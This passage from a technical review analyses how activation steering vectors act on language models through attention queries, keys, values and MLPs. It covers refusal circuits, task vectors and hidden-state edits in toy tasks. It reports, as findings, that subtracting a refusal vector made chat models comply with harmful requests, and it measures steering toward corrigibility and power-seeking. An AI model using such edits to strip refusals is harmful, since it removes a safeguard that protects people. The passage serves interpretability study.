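The last two terms come from the shift in the keys and don't depend on $j$. They change the scores of all positions by the same amount, and the softmax ignores a constant added to all its inputs. Only the second term, which comes from the shift in the query, changes the attention pattern. For any two positions $j$ and $l$,

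$$\frac{a'_{ij}}{a'_{il}}=\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{il}}\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(W_Qv)^{\top}(k_j-k_l)}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)$$

An attention head might give three positions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A key shift that adds 2 to every score leaves these weights unchanged, but a query shift that adds 1 to only the third score changes them to 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23.

*DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) proves this as Proposition 1, for any vectors added separately to a head's queries, keys and values. Proposition 2 shows that adding a mean-difference vector to the normalized input of an attention layer has the same effect as adding the mean differences of the queries and values in every head, all at the same strength. This follows because queries and values are linear functions of the layer's input, and the key shift cancels.

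### Where the cancellation fails

Ordinary steering adds the vector before normalization, which divides by a different length at each position. The head therefore receives $c_j\,\gamma\odot(h_j+\alpha v)$, where $\gamma$ is the gain and $c_j=\sqrt d/\lVert h_j+\alpha v\rVert$. Cheng and colleagues work through this case for the values. The vector's direct contribution to the head's output becomes

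$$\alpha\Big(\sum_{j\le i}a'_{ij}\,c_j\Big)\,W_OW_V(\gamma\odot v)$$

Its direction is still the same for every prompt, but its size now depends on the lengths of the streams that the head reads from.

The key shift is also multiplied by $c_j$, so it no longer cancels exactly. If it adds 2 to the score at a typical position, it adds about 2.2 where the steered stream is 10% shorter, which raises that position's relative attention weight by about 25%. If the stream at the first position is 20 times as long as elsewhere, the key shift adds only 0.1 there, and the other positions' weights relative to the first increase by a factor of nearly 7.

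Strong steering also flattens attention patterns, even if $v$ contributes nothing to the queries or keys. At a relative strength of 1, a perpendicular vector shrinks the text's contribution to both the query and the key to 0.71 of its original size, which halves the scores that come from the text alone. A head that gave one position 55 times the weight of another would then give it about 7 times the weight.

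Rotary position encoding is a second complication. Most recent models rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so that scores depend on the distance between tokens. Torop and colleagues leave this out of their derivation but note that the argument extends to it with minor modifications. A vector added to the keys after the rotation still cancels. A vector added to the residual stream enters the keys before the rotation, and its contribution to the score becomes $\alpha\,q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}W_Kv$, where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for that distance. The vector can therefore make a head favor certain distances, regardless of which tokens are there. Some pairs of coordinates rotate so slowly that their part of this term barely varies over a short text and nearly cancels.

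The cancellation fails completely if the researcher adds the vector at only one position $p$, as with function vectors, because the key shift then changes only the score of $p$. If a later token gives $p$ a weight of 0.1 and the key shift adds 2 to $p$'s score, the weight rises to 0.45. The value contribution becomes $\alpha\,a'_{ip}W_OW_Vv$, so it also depends on this weight. Contrastive activation addition adds the vector at every position after the prompt, so the key shift cancels among those positions but not between them and the prompt.

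Even when the researcher adds the vector at every position, the argument applies only to the vector itself. After the first steered block, the residual stream also contains other layers' responses to the vector, which differ between positions. The algebra also doesn't establish how much the query shift matters in practice.

### Finding the connections that carry the effect

Cheng and colleagues measured this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, all chat models. They studied refusal because steering controls it reliably. They steered one layer in each model. Adding their vector made the models decline harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

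A researcher would test a single edge between two components directly by putting the edge's steered value into an unsteered run and measuring the change in output. The measure $m$ was the logit of the token the steered model prefers minus the logit of the token the unsteered model prefers.

Since testing every edge this way would take too long, Cheng and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each edge from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $w$, they computed

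$$\mathrm{IE}(u\to w)\approx\big(o_u^{\text{steered}}-o_u^{\text{base}}\big)^{\top}\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\, m\big(h+\tfrac tT\alpha v\big)}{\partial z_w}$$

where $o_u$ is the output of $u$, $z_w$ is the input to $w$ and $T=10$. The first factor is the change that steering causes in the output of $u$. The second is the sensitivity of $m$ to the input of $w$, averaged over ten steering strengths. A single gradient at $\alpha=0$ would miss any component that responds only to stronger steering.

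Researchers usually apply this method to one predicted token. To cover whole responses, Cheng and colleagues ran the model twice on the same finished response, once with steering and once without. They treated each token as a separate test, skipped the positions where both runs preferred the same next token, and averaged the results from the rest. They did this for harmful and harmless requests, using both steered and unsteered responses. They kept only the requests on which steering changed the outcome, so the results can't explain why steering sometimes fails.

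They then assembled the most important edges into circuits, which are connected subgraphs that run from the steered layer to the output. To test a circuit, they steered the model while holding every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. They called a circuit faithful if it kept at least 85% of the steering effect on $m$.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges above the steered layer | 8,790 | 124,441 | 195,865 |
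| Edges in the faithful circuit | 900 | 13,500 | 16,100 |
| Share of all edges | 10% | 11% | 8% |

The edges outside the circuit had almost no effect on their own at any circuit size tested. But the figure of about 10% makes the effect seem more concentrated than it is. Of all edges, 69% to 81% lead to queries or keys, mainly because each head's query counts as a separate destination, and few of these edges matter. The circuits contain 25% to 30% of the edges that lead to values, MLPs or the unembedding.

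Cheng and colleagues also compared three types of vector in Gemma and Llama: a mean difference, a vector trained on single responses and a vector trained on contrasting pairs. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet when the researchers compared two vectors' circuits, the larger circuit contained at least about 90% of the smaller one's edges. One vector's circuit also preserved most of another vector's effect, while a random circuit of twice the size preserved less than 10%.

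Vectors with low cosine similarity can therefore work through the same components, but the overlap doesn't show that the edges carry the same signals. The overlap also applies only to vectors added at the same layer, so it doesn't contradict the suggestion in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that vectors added at different layers use different mechanisms.

The most important edges rarely led to queries or keys. The table shows, for the mean-difference vector, where the top 100 edges in Gemma, the top 1,000 in Llama and the top 1,500 in Qwen ended.

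| Destination | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| Keys | 0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Values | 16% | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| MLPs | 50% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Unembedding | 34% | 7.8% | 14.2% |

At least half of these edges led to MLPs. Only 24% of the edges in Gemma, 10% in Llama and 8% in Qwen started at the steered layer. Most started at a later attention head or MLP, so most of the important signals had already passed through another component.

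### Freezing attention scores and values

In separate tests, Cheng and colleagues blocked part of the model's response to the mean-difference vector during text generation. To freeze the attention scores, they ran the model without steering before each new token and saved its attention weights, then ran the steered model on the same text with the saved weights in every layer. They froze the values in the same way.

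Two other tests blocked only the vector's direct contribution. One subtracted the normalized vector from the input to every head's value projection, and the other subtracted the vector from the input to every MLP. Both left in place any changes that steering had caused in earlier layers' outputs.

The table gives the loss of steering effect in percentage points of the compliance rate. In each cell, the first number is for adding the vector on harmless requests and the second for subtracting it on harmful ones.

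| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores frozen | 3 / 6 | 11 / 15 | 5 / 13 | 8.83 |
| Values frozen | 57 / 74 | 96 / 60 | 47 / 50 | 64.00 |
| Direct value contribution removed | 35 / 60 | 86 / 38 | 17 / 46 | 47.00 |
| Direct MLP input removed | 29 / 23 | 50 / 76 | 60 / 33 | 45.17 |

Cheng and colleagues report these losses as percentages, but they are percentage-point differences between two rates. With nothing frozen, steering changed the compliance rate by about 89 points on average. Freezing the attention scores therefore removed about a tenth of the effect, and freezing the values removed about 72%.

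The algebra helps explain why freezing the attention scores causes only a small loss. The researchers added the vector at every position, so a head picks up roughly the same value contribution from it whichever positions the head attends to. Steering can also still influence attention through the generated text, because the saved attention weights come from a model run on the steered response so far. If a refusal has already begun, heads can still attend to it.

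The results don't show that attention matters more than MLPs. Freezing the values blocks every change that reaches them, including those passed on by earlier layers, whereas the MLP test removes only the vector itself. The comparable figures are the losses from removing each direct contribution, 47.00 and 45.17 points. With 100 requests per test, that difference could easily be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the model and the sign of the vector. In Llama, removing the direct value contribution caused the larger loss when the researchers added the vector, and removing the direct MLP input caused the larger loss when they subtracted it. Qwen showed the opposite pattern.

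The losses from freezing the values and from removing the direct MLP input add up to 109 points, more than the 89 points that steering achieved, so the losses can't be read as shares of the total effect. The routes depend on each other. An MLP may need both the vector and an attention head's response to it, so blocking either one can stop the effect.

Removing the direct value contribution accounts for 73% of the loss from freezing the values. Most of the vector's effect through attention values therefore seems to come from heads processing the vector directly, without involving other layers.

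### Reading the vector through an attention head

The direct contribution to a head's output always points in the same direction, so researchers can study it without running the model on any text. Cheng and colleagues call this direction the head's steering value vector:

$$\mathrm{svv}^{h}(v)=W_O^{h}W_V^{h}\,(\gamma\odot v)$$

Applying the logit lens to the head's contribution shows which tokens the head promotes in response to steering. The head's attention weights and the normalization change only the length of this contribution, so the ranking of tokens is the same for every prompt.

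In Gemma, the logit lens gave mostly meaningless tokens, such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps", for the raw vector trained on single responses. It gave "prohibition", "forbidding" and "prevention" for the steering value vector of one head in layer 16, and "integrity" and "honesty" for that of a head in layer 22. Llama's mean-difference vector was also unreadable until the researchers passed it through the heads.

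A steering vector that the logit lens can't read can still have a strong and specific reprocessed effect, because the unembedding and the attention heads read different directions. Suppose the unembedding responds only to the first coordinate of the residual stream, and the steering vector lies entirely along the second. The logit lens shows nothing when applied to the vector, but a head that copies the second coordinate into the first lets the vector affect the logits.

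One Gemma head worked against the steering. Its steering value vector gave incoherent tokens, but the negative of that vector gave tokens related to harm, so the head apparently removes harm-related content from the stream. Cheng and colleagues suggest that representing a concept well in some heads may force others to represent its opposite.

Some of these readings are less convincing than others. The researchers hand-picked the displayed tokens from the top 20, sometimes after flipping the sign, which gave them more chances to find a relevant word. The full list for the head in layer 16 is mostly about prohibition, but the list for a head in layer 17 mixes "never" with "ciudad" and "jButton".

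The layer-16 head also gave words about prohibition for all three types of vector. The vectors may share a component that this head reads. But a head's output can vary in only a few hundred directions, so this head might promote such words for many unrelated inputs. Passing random vectors through it would help distinguish these explanations.

### Removing most of the vector's coordinates

Cheng and colleagues also found that refusal steering needs few of the vector's coordinates. They set coordinates to zero where the average gradient of $m$ was small, and most of the effect remained with about 85% of the coordinates zeroed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama.

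Redundancy explains part of this. Removing up to about 40% of the coordinates at random preserved most of the effect, as did removing up to about 80% when starting with the smallest values. The remaining coordinates also overlapped across the three types of vector more than expected by chance. The vectors are therefore similar in some of the coordinates that matter for refusal and differ more in the rest.

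The removed coordinates had little effect on refusal, but they may have offset some of the side effects of the coordinates that were kept. On a broad collection of texts, steering Gemma with the full vector raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 12.8 to 17.6. Removing 84% of the coordinates shortened the vector but raised perplexity further, to 20.1. Llama and Qwen showed the same pattern.

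All these results concern a single concept at one layer per model. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their findings may be specific to refusal. They also didn't examine what happens inside the MLPs, although MLPs receive at least half of the most important edges.

### When changing the attention pattern does steer the model

Torop and colleagues provide evidence that attention patterns can matter. They computed separate mean-difference vectors for the queries and values of individual heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Adding a vector only to the queries changes the attention weights in the steered heads but adds nothing to the values they copy, so any effect must begin with a change in where those heads attend.

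The experiments steered the model towards several behaviors, including corrigibility, which here means accepting correction or changes to one's goals. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 4 for corrigibility and power-seeking. For truthfulness, the table gives the percentage of correct choices in the multiple-choice test and the percentage of answers in the open test that were both true and informative.

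| Behavior and model | Unsteered | Queries only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, Llama | 1.94 | 3.29 | 2.93 | 3.49 |
| Corrigibility, Gemma | 1.56 | 2.66 | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| Power-seeking, Llama | 1.83 | 2.54 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
| Power-seeking, Gemma | 1.62 | 1.73 | 2.57 | 2.70 |
| Truthfulness, multiple choice, Llama | 72.0 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 84.4 |
| Truthfulness, open answers, Llama | 46.1 | 65.8 | 83.1 | 80.7 |

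Changing only the queries affected corrigibility in Llama more than changing only the values did, but it hardly affected power-seeking in Gemma. On truthfulness, changing the queries worked better when the prompt listed the possible answers and worse when the model had to write its own. Torop and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice prompt already contains the right answer, so it can help for an attention head to give that answer more weight.

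These findings are compatible with the small loss that Cheng and colleagues measured when they froze the attention scores. Torop and colleagues found that the largest steering strength at which the model still wrote coherent answers was three to eight times higher for queries than for values, across models and behaviors. When they steered the input to the attention layers, which shifts both by the same factor, the limit was close to the one for values. A vector added to the residual stream has the same restriction, so the change in the values probably harms text quality before the query shift is large enough to have much effect.

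The two experiments used different models and behaviors, so this explanation is untested. One could test it by freezing the attention scores while steering Llama 3.1 8B towards corrigibility with an ordinary residual-stream vector.

### Learned task vectors and attention values

Vectors added at one position depend differently on the attention pattern. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, used gradient descent to train a vector that makes a model perform a task without examples. In their main experiments, they added it at the last token of the prompt. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven tasks, compared with 37.3% for function vectors.

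The trained vectors also kept some of their effect in late layers, where function vectors fail. The sharp drop with depth that Todd and colleagues saw therefore can't be due only to too few remaining layers. A vector trained for late layers can work there because training can point it more directly at the answer tokens.

To test whether the vectors work through attention values, Yang and colleagues passed a trained vector $\theta$ through every later head and added the results:

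$$\hat\theta_{OV}=\sum_{h}W_O^{h}W_V^{h}\,\theta$$

They rescaled this sum to the length of $\theta$ and added it at the original layer in place of $\theta$. They also added $\theta$ at the last layer to restore its direct effect, though leaving this out made practically no difference. The substitute recovered much of the accuracy gain in Llama 3.1 8B. It also worked in four of the other seven models but failed in the other three.

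Yang and colleagues then built a similar substitute from MLPs by feeding $\theta$ alone into each one and adding the outputs. It recovered much less accuracy, and combining it with the attention substitute did no better than the attention substitute alone. They conclude that $\theta$ acts mainly through attention values.

That conclusion is too strong because MLPs are nonlinear. An MLP's response to steering is the difference between its outputs with and without the vector, on a stream that also contains the text, and its output for $\theta$ alone can be completely different. The procedure works better for attention, where the value contribution is linear and needs only a change of scale. Even there, the substitute passes through all the later layers again, including the MLPs, so its success shows that the summed head outputs form a good task vector, but not how much of the original effect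 went through the heads.

Another test gave more consistent results. Yang and colleagues scored each later attention head by multiplying the size of its output by how sensitive the correct answer's probability was to that output. In all eight models, setting the top 10% of heads to zero reduced accuracy far more than zeroing random heads. Some of these heads may matter for the task even without the vector, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure only the vector's effect through them.

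In every model, many of these heads were in the layers just after the one where the vector was added. Random heads gave much of their attention to the first token of the prompt, while the important heads gave more to the last few tokens. This fits the algebra for a vector added at a single position, since a head can read the vector only in proportion to the attention weight it gives that position. Testing whether the vector itself attracts this attention would require freezing the attention scores.

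### Rotating an early vector towards the answer

Yang and colleagues also examined the combined effect of all the later layers on a task that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They added many noisy copies of $\theta$ and fitted a matrix $W$ to predict the change in the final stream from the added vector. Like the Jacobian, $W$ replaces the later layers with a linear map, but it is fitted to changes of realistic size.

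To check the fit, they used $W$ to build a new vector that should raise the logits of both "positive" and "negative". At most layers, this vector worked about as well as the trained one.

Any square matrix can be written as $W=Q\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ stretches vectors along perpendicular directions and $Q$ rotates them (possibly with a reflection). Applying $Q$ alone turned an early vector substantially towards the unembedding vectors of the two labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens gave irrelevant tokens for the early vector before the rotation and task-related tokens after it. Late vectors already pointed roughly in that direction, and the remaining layers mainly changed their length. When the researchers steered successive layers of this model, the pattern switched at layers 18 to 20.

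This agrees with what Cheng and colleagues saw in single heads, where an unreadable vector became readable after passing through $W_OW_V$. Yang and colleagues attribute the rotation mainly to the heads, but $W$ also covers the MLPs, so the fit can't separate the heads' contribution from the MLPs'.

A linear map also can't explain how the model chooses the right label, because it gives the same change for every sentence and the reconstructed vector promotes both labels. The vector makes the model answer with one of the two labels, but the choice between them must come from how the model processes the sentence.

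A transfer test supports this reading. Yang and colleagues applied a vector trained on a true-or-false task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, to a second task with the same two labels. Accuracy was 46%, about what guessing between the labels would give. On the other tasks they tried, which had different labels, it was at most 1.3%.

### What a steering vector does in an MLP

It is harder to isolate an MLP's response because it has no counterpart to the steering value vector. In many recent models, each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream,

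$$\sigma(g^{\top}x)\,(u^{\top}x)$$

where $g$ and $u$ are its two sets of input weights. Suppose steering adds 1 to $u^{\top}x$ and leaves $g^{\top}x$ unchanged. If the text sets the first factor to 0.1, the neuron's activation rises by 0.1, while if the text sets it to 2, the activation rises by 2. The direction that the neuron writes to the stream is fixed, but the mix of neurons that respond changes with the text. The MLP's total response can therefore change direction from one token to the next, whereas a head's direct value contribution can only change length.

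*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes steering with a vector that points along an MLP neuron's output weights. Adding this vector just after that MLP is the same as raising the neuron's activation by a fixed amount at every token. In a small Qwen 2.5 model with 4,864 neurons per MLP and an 896-dimensional residual stream, one such addition was equivalent to raising a neuron's activation by 37.4. That neuron's mean activation on a set of philosophy texts was 0.27.

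The same identity applies to most steering vectors. There are more than five times as many neurons as stream coordinates, so the neurons' output weights almost certainly span the whole stream. Infinitely many combinations of neuron activations can therefore produce any given vector, and we can't tell from the vector alone which neurons would normally write it.

To find which neurons read the vector, a researcher has to compare their activations on the same text with and without steering, then block the neurons whose activations change. Cheng and colleagues recommend applying their patching method to MLPs in future work. Other researchers look for sparse autoencoder features, rather than individual neurons, that read the vector.

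## Tasks with a known hidden state: does steering write what the model computes from?

Freezing experiments identify which components carry a steering vector's effect, but not what those components use the vector for. The vector might change a variable that later layers compute with, or it might only push the output towards a particular answer.

Suppose a model keeps a running total of 5 and the next instruction is to add 3. With a steering vector applied, it answers 9 instead of 8. The vector may have changed the stored total to 6, or it may just have raised the logit of "9". A researcher can test which happened by keeping the vector and changing the instruction to "double it". The model would now answer 12 if it were working from a total of 6, whereas a vector that just raised the logit of "9" would still favor 9.

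This test requires a known rule for updating the state, because otherwise we can't tell what the model should answer after a real change of state. Personas and sentiments have no such rule, so researchers have used games and small mathematical systems.

### Editing the board in Othello-playing models

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change color. The training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions. Nonlinear probes could still recover the contents of the squares from the model's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

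To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors any illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorized the right moves for such boards, so it probably computes them from the stored position.

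Simple vector addition works just as well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can recover the board state if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Both groups had to edit several layers. Li and colleagues explain that attention in later layers brings in unedited board information from earlier positions. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original color, and the change lasted only when they repeated the edit in later layers. A similar process could explain why the shift vanished after single-layer steering in *Stories in Space*.

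The model also uses information other than the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating the board and then predicting legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the right moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. They found that board edits still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average, and therefore suggest that the model uses more than one circuit.

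### A walk with a hidden bit

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task in which editing one token at one layer can change what the model computes from. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language models to read a starting state and a list of moves, and write the state after each move.

There are eight possible states. In one version of the task they form the group $Q_8$, which consists of 1, $i$, $j$, $k$ and their negatives. Each move multiplies the current state from the left by $i$, $j$ or one of their inverses, according to the rules

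$$i^2=j^2=k^2=-1,\qquad ij=k,\quad jk=i,\quad ki=j$$

Swapping two different symbols reverses the sign of their product. The visible part of the state is the symbol without its sign, which depends only on how many times each move has occurred. The hidden bit is the sign, 0 for plus and 1 for minus, which depends on the order of the moves. Starting from 1, the move $j$ followed by $i$ gives $ij=k$, while $i$ followed by $j$ gives $ji=-k$.

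The other version uses $D_8$, the eight symmetries of a square. The same moves change the visible part in the same way, but the hidden bit follows a different rule. In both versions, the model writes the visible part and the hidden bit as separate tokens.

A $Q_8$ walk starts at 1. The move $j$ leads to $j$, and the move $i$ then leads to $k$, so the model writes a hidden bit of 0. A researcher then edits the activation at that token to represent $-k$, without changing the written token. The correct continuation depends on both the edit and the next move.

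| Next move | From the original state $k$ | From the edited state $-k$ |
|---|---|---|
| $j$ | $jk=i$, hidden bit 0 | $j(-k)=-i$, hidden bit 1 |
| $i$ | $ik=-j$, hidden bit 1 | $i(-k)=j$, hidden bit 0 |

A vector that only pushed the output towards 1 would give the edited answer for the move $j$ but not for the move $i$. The edit should also affect later steps. If the moves $j$ and $i$ follow the move $i$, the original walk goes from $k$ to $i$ and then to $-1$, while the edited one goes from $-k$ to $-i$ and then to 1.

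### Writing the opposite bit

In the main experiments, Shih and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a correct trace up to the current state and edited the layer-12 activation at the hidden-bit token. They took the average activation for the state with the opposite bit, subtracted the average for the current state, and added the part of this difference that lay in a 16-dimensional subspace. The edit is therefore a mean-difference steering vector, added at a single position without rescaling.

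The next bit matched the rule applied to the edited state in 80% of cases in $Q_8$ and 91% in $D_8$. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in directions perpendicular to the chosen subspace, produced a match in about 2% of cases. The bit has only two values, so after these edits the model nearly always continued from the original state. The full effect needed only one dimension in $Q_8$ and two in $D_8$.

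In the move-swap control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move, as in the two rows of the table. Using cases where the two moves lead to different bits, they measured how often the model gave the bit for the right move, minus how often it gave the bit for the wrong one. If the edit only pushed the model towards one bit regardless of the move, this difference would be about zero on balanced examples. It was 0.57 in $Q_8$ and 0.68 in $D_8$.

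The conflicting-continuation control tests whether the model copies the next bit from the inserted activation. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so an activation taken from another trace might already contain that trace's next bit. Shih and colleagues inserted an activation from a single real occurrence of the counterfactual state, choosing traces in which the next bit differed from the one the current move required. The model gave the bit the current move required in 80% of $Q_8$ cases and 90% of $D_8$ cases. In the remaining cases, the model may have copied the bit or the edit may have failed, because both give the same bit.

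Together, these controls rule out a fixed push towards an answer. They can't rule out a mechanism that reverses whatever bit would have come next, because in both groups flipping a state's hidden bit always flips the next state's hidden bit, whichever move follows. That mechanism would still have to combine the edit with the result of the move.

The edited variable is also unusually explicit, since the model has just written it as a token, and the edit may just make later layers misread that token. Probes could read the bit perfectly in every model tested, but the edit had no effect beyond chance in the original Qwen model or in one trained to write only the final answer. Those two models also couldn't compute the next bit in $Q_8$ (probes for it were only 52% to 54% accurate), so they had no working update rule to apply to an edited state.

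The result also held in Mistral 7B, with 93% agreement in $Q_8$ and 94% in $D_8$. It was weaker when the Qwen model generated its own trace. Among traces that were correct up to the edit, the next bit followed the edited state in 66% of $Q_8$ cases and 90% of $D_8$ cases, and the final answer followed it in 72% and 85%, respectively.

Shih and colleagues also located the later layers that use the bit. In $Q_8$, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the effect. In $D_8$, the most important connection accounted for only 24% of the effect, and a set of four accounted for 69%. So even a variable that occupies one or two dimensions can affect later computation through several attention connections.

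### A function vector on the same task

Shih and colleagues then steered the $Q_8$ model with a function vector built from the outputs of five attention heads. They added it at the same token and layer as their edit of the hidden bit, which they call the register edit. In 64% of new examples, the steered model produced the next bit that the edited state required, so the vector's effect on behavior was fairly similar to the register edit's.

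The function vector itself was quite different from the matching register edit. It was 2.19 times as long, the median cosine between the two was 0.25, and only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector doesn't write directly to the register, though later layers might still convert it into the register's form.

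But the function vector may still work partly by changing the register directly, with much of the rest of the vector unnecessary. It is 2.19 times as long as the register edit and has a cosine of 0.25 with it, so its component along the edit is a little over half as long as the edit. A random vector would have only about 0.4% of its squared length in the subspace. Removing the function vector's component in the subspace and steering with what remains would test this.

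### Transplanting the model's own activation

Ordinary word tasks have no known update rule, so for these Shih and colleagues tested the weaker hypothesis that function vectors recreate the activation the model naturally reaches when it performs the task. If they do, copying that activation into another run should have a similar effect to adding the vector, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural change.

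For each query, they wrote a correct prompt with ten worked examples and a shuffled prompt with the answers reassigned, so that "dog" might go with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". They intervened only on the last token of the shuffled prompt. The score is the gain in the log-odds of the right answer over another answer from the same set. For reference, they also replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt after every remaining block. These replacements include the input to the unembedding, so the reference gain is essentially the correct prompt's advantage over the shuffled one.

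The table gives each gain as a fraction of the reference, averaged over 64 new prompts per model. Qwen2.5 7B, steered at block 7, converted verbs from present to past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B, steered at block 8, translated from English to Spanish.

| Intervention at one block | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
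| Function vector, full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Prompt's own natural change, enlarged | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Function vector for the other task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

Copying the natural activation produced less than 2% of the reference gain in both models. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They had almost no effect when scaled down to the natural size.

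The effect at natural size is about what a linear response would give. Dividing Qwen's full-strength effect of 0.544 by 77 gives 0.007, which matches the measured value. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.03, which is within the margin of error of the measured 0.017. The small vector's failure is therefore not evidence of a threshold or of later layers specifically damping small changes.

The last four rows test whether the direction matters, using vectors of the same length as the full-strength function vector. In Llama, only the function vector for the task clearly helped. In Qwen, the vector for the other task and the enlarged natural changes worked at least as well. The shuffled examples may mislead Qwen, so a disturbance that made it rely less on them could favor the right verb without conveying anything about past tense. The two tests also used different tasks, layers and strengths,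 so the contrast may not reflect a general difference between the models.

### Why the transplant may have failed

The layer where the vectors were added may explain much of the result. Shih and colleagues added the function vectors at block 7 or 8, but the attention heads that supplied them are in layers 13 to 18. At block 7 or 8, the last token's activations can't yet contain those heads' outputs, even on the correct prompt. The function vector therefore adds early what the model normally writes later, so the natural change at that depth may be the wrong standard for judging its size. The vectors were still large compared with the heads' outputs, because Shih and colleagues multiplied the averaged outputs by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama.

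Transplants do work at other layers. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the last token's activation from a prompt with worked examples and an unrelated query. They used it to replace the corresponding activation in a prompt with a new query and no examples. Across 18 tasks, the transplant at the best middle layer kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy that examples gave, while the unmodified model reached only 10% to 20% of it without examples.

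Hendel and colleagues also inserted an activation from one task into a prompt with examples of another. The model then performed the first task with 77% to 95% accuracy in three pairs of tasks. A natural activation at a single layer can therefore change which task a model performs, at least for simple tasks with one-token answers.

Some tasks may also depend on several positions at once. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), transplanting the last token's activation worked for a knowledge task but left accuracy near chance (50%) on a categorization task. Shih and colleagues replaced only the last token's activation, so the earlier tokens still carried information from the shuffled examples. They note that their result doesn't rule out a task state at another position or layer, or one distributed over several activations.

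### Removing the vector again

If later layers quickly turned the vector into a lasting task state, the model could then perform the task without the vector. To test this, Shih and colleagues added function vectors at their usual block and subtracted them at a later one. This removes $\alpha v$ but keeps everything the blocks in between added in response.

The experiments covered 14 vectors, seven in Qwen and seven in Llama, on four word tasks. In every case, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the vector was subtracted late. Much of the effect first survived when the subtraction came at blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. By that depth, other vectors of comparable size had also begun to affect the answers, so the surviving effect isn't clear evidence of a separate task state.

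These results suggest that later blocks keep reading the vector directly through most of the remaining layers. This fits the large losses that Cheng and colleagues saw when they removed a refusal vector's direct contributions to attention values and MLPs. The vectors' direct effect on the output seems small, since adding them only after the final block gave effects of −0.03 in Qwen and 0.06 in Llama. However, Shih and colleagues treat the supplementary experiment that includes this test as inconclusive because another of its conditions narrowly missed a numerical tolerance.

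Subtracting the full vector can overcorrect, though. If the blocks in between have already cancelled 30% of it, the subtraction leaves $-0.3\,\alpha v$, which could interfere with the task and hide a state that had formed.

In a final experiment, Shih and colleagues tested whether the vector simply pushes the model toward the correct answer. They assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%. If the vector were a general signal for correctness, its push would have reversed with the swap. Instead, the part of the effect that followed the correct label was slightly negative in both models, while another part stayed with the same label after the swap.

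The attention heads with the largest causal effect on a task also need not be the ones that represent its concept most consistently. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by their causal effect on the task and, separately, by how similarly they represent a concept across question formats. The top 20 heads in the two rankings had almost no overlap.

### Different vectors with the same effect

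Many different steering vectors can also produce the same behavior. As with Tan and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, they can have the same first-order effect on the outputs that a researcher measures. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to all the logits and conclude that behavior alone can't identify the direction that represents a concept.

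Their version requires a direction that changes none of the logits on any prompt. Such a direction may not exist, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the Jacobian differs between prompts. The argument is more likely to hold for a limited test of behavior, such as a classifier score.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including politeness and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector changed the classifiers' trait scores for the models' texts by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. But a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering did.

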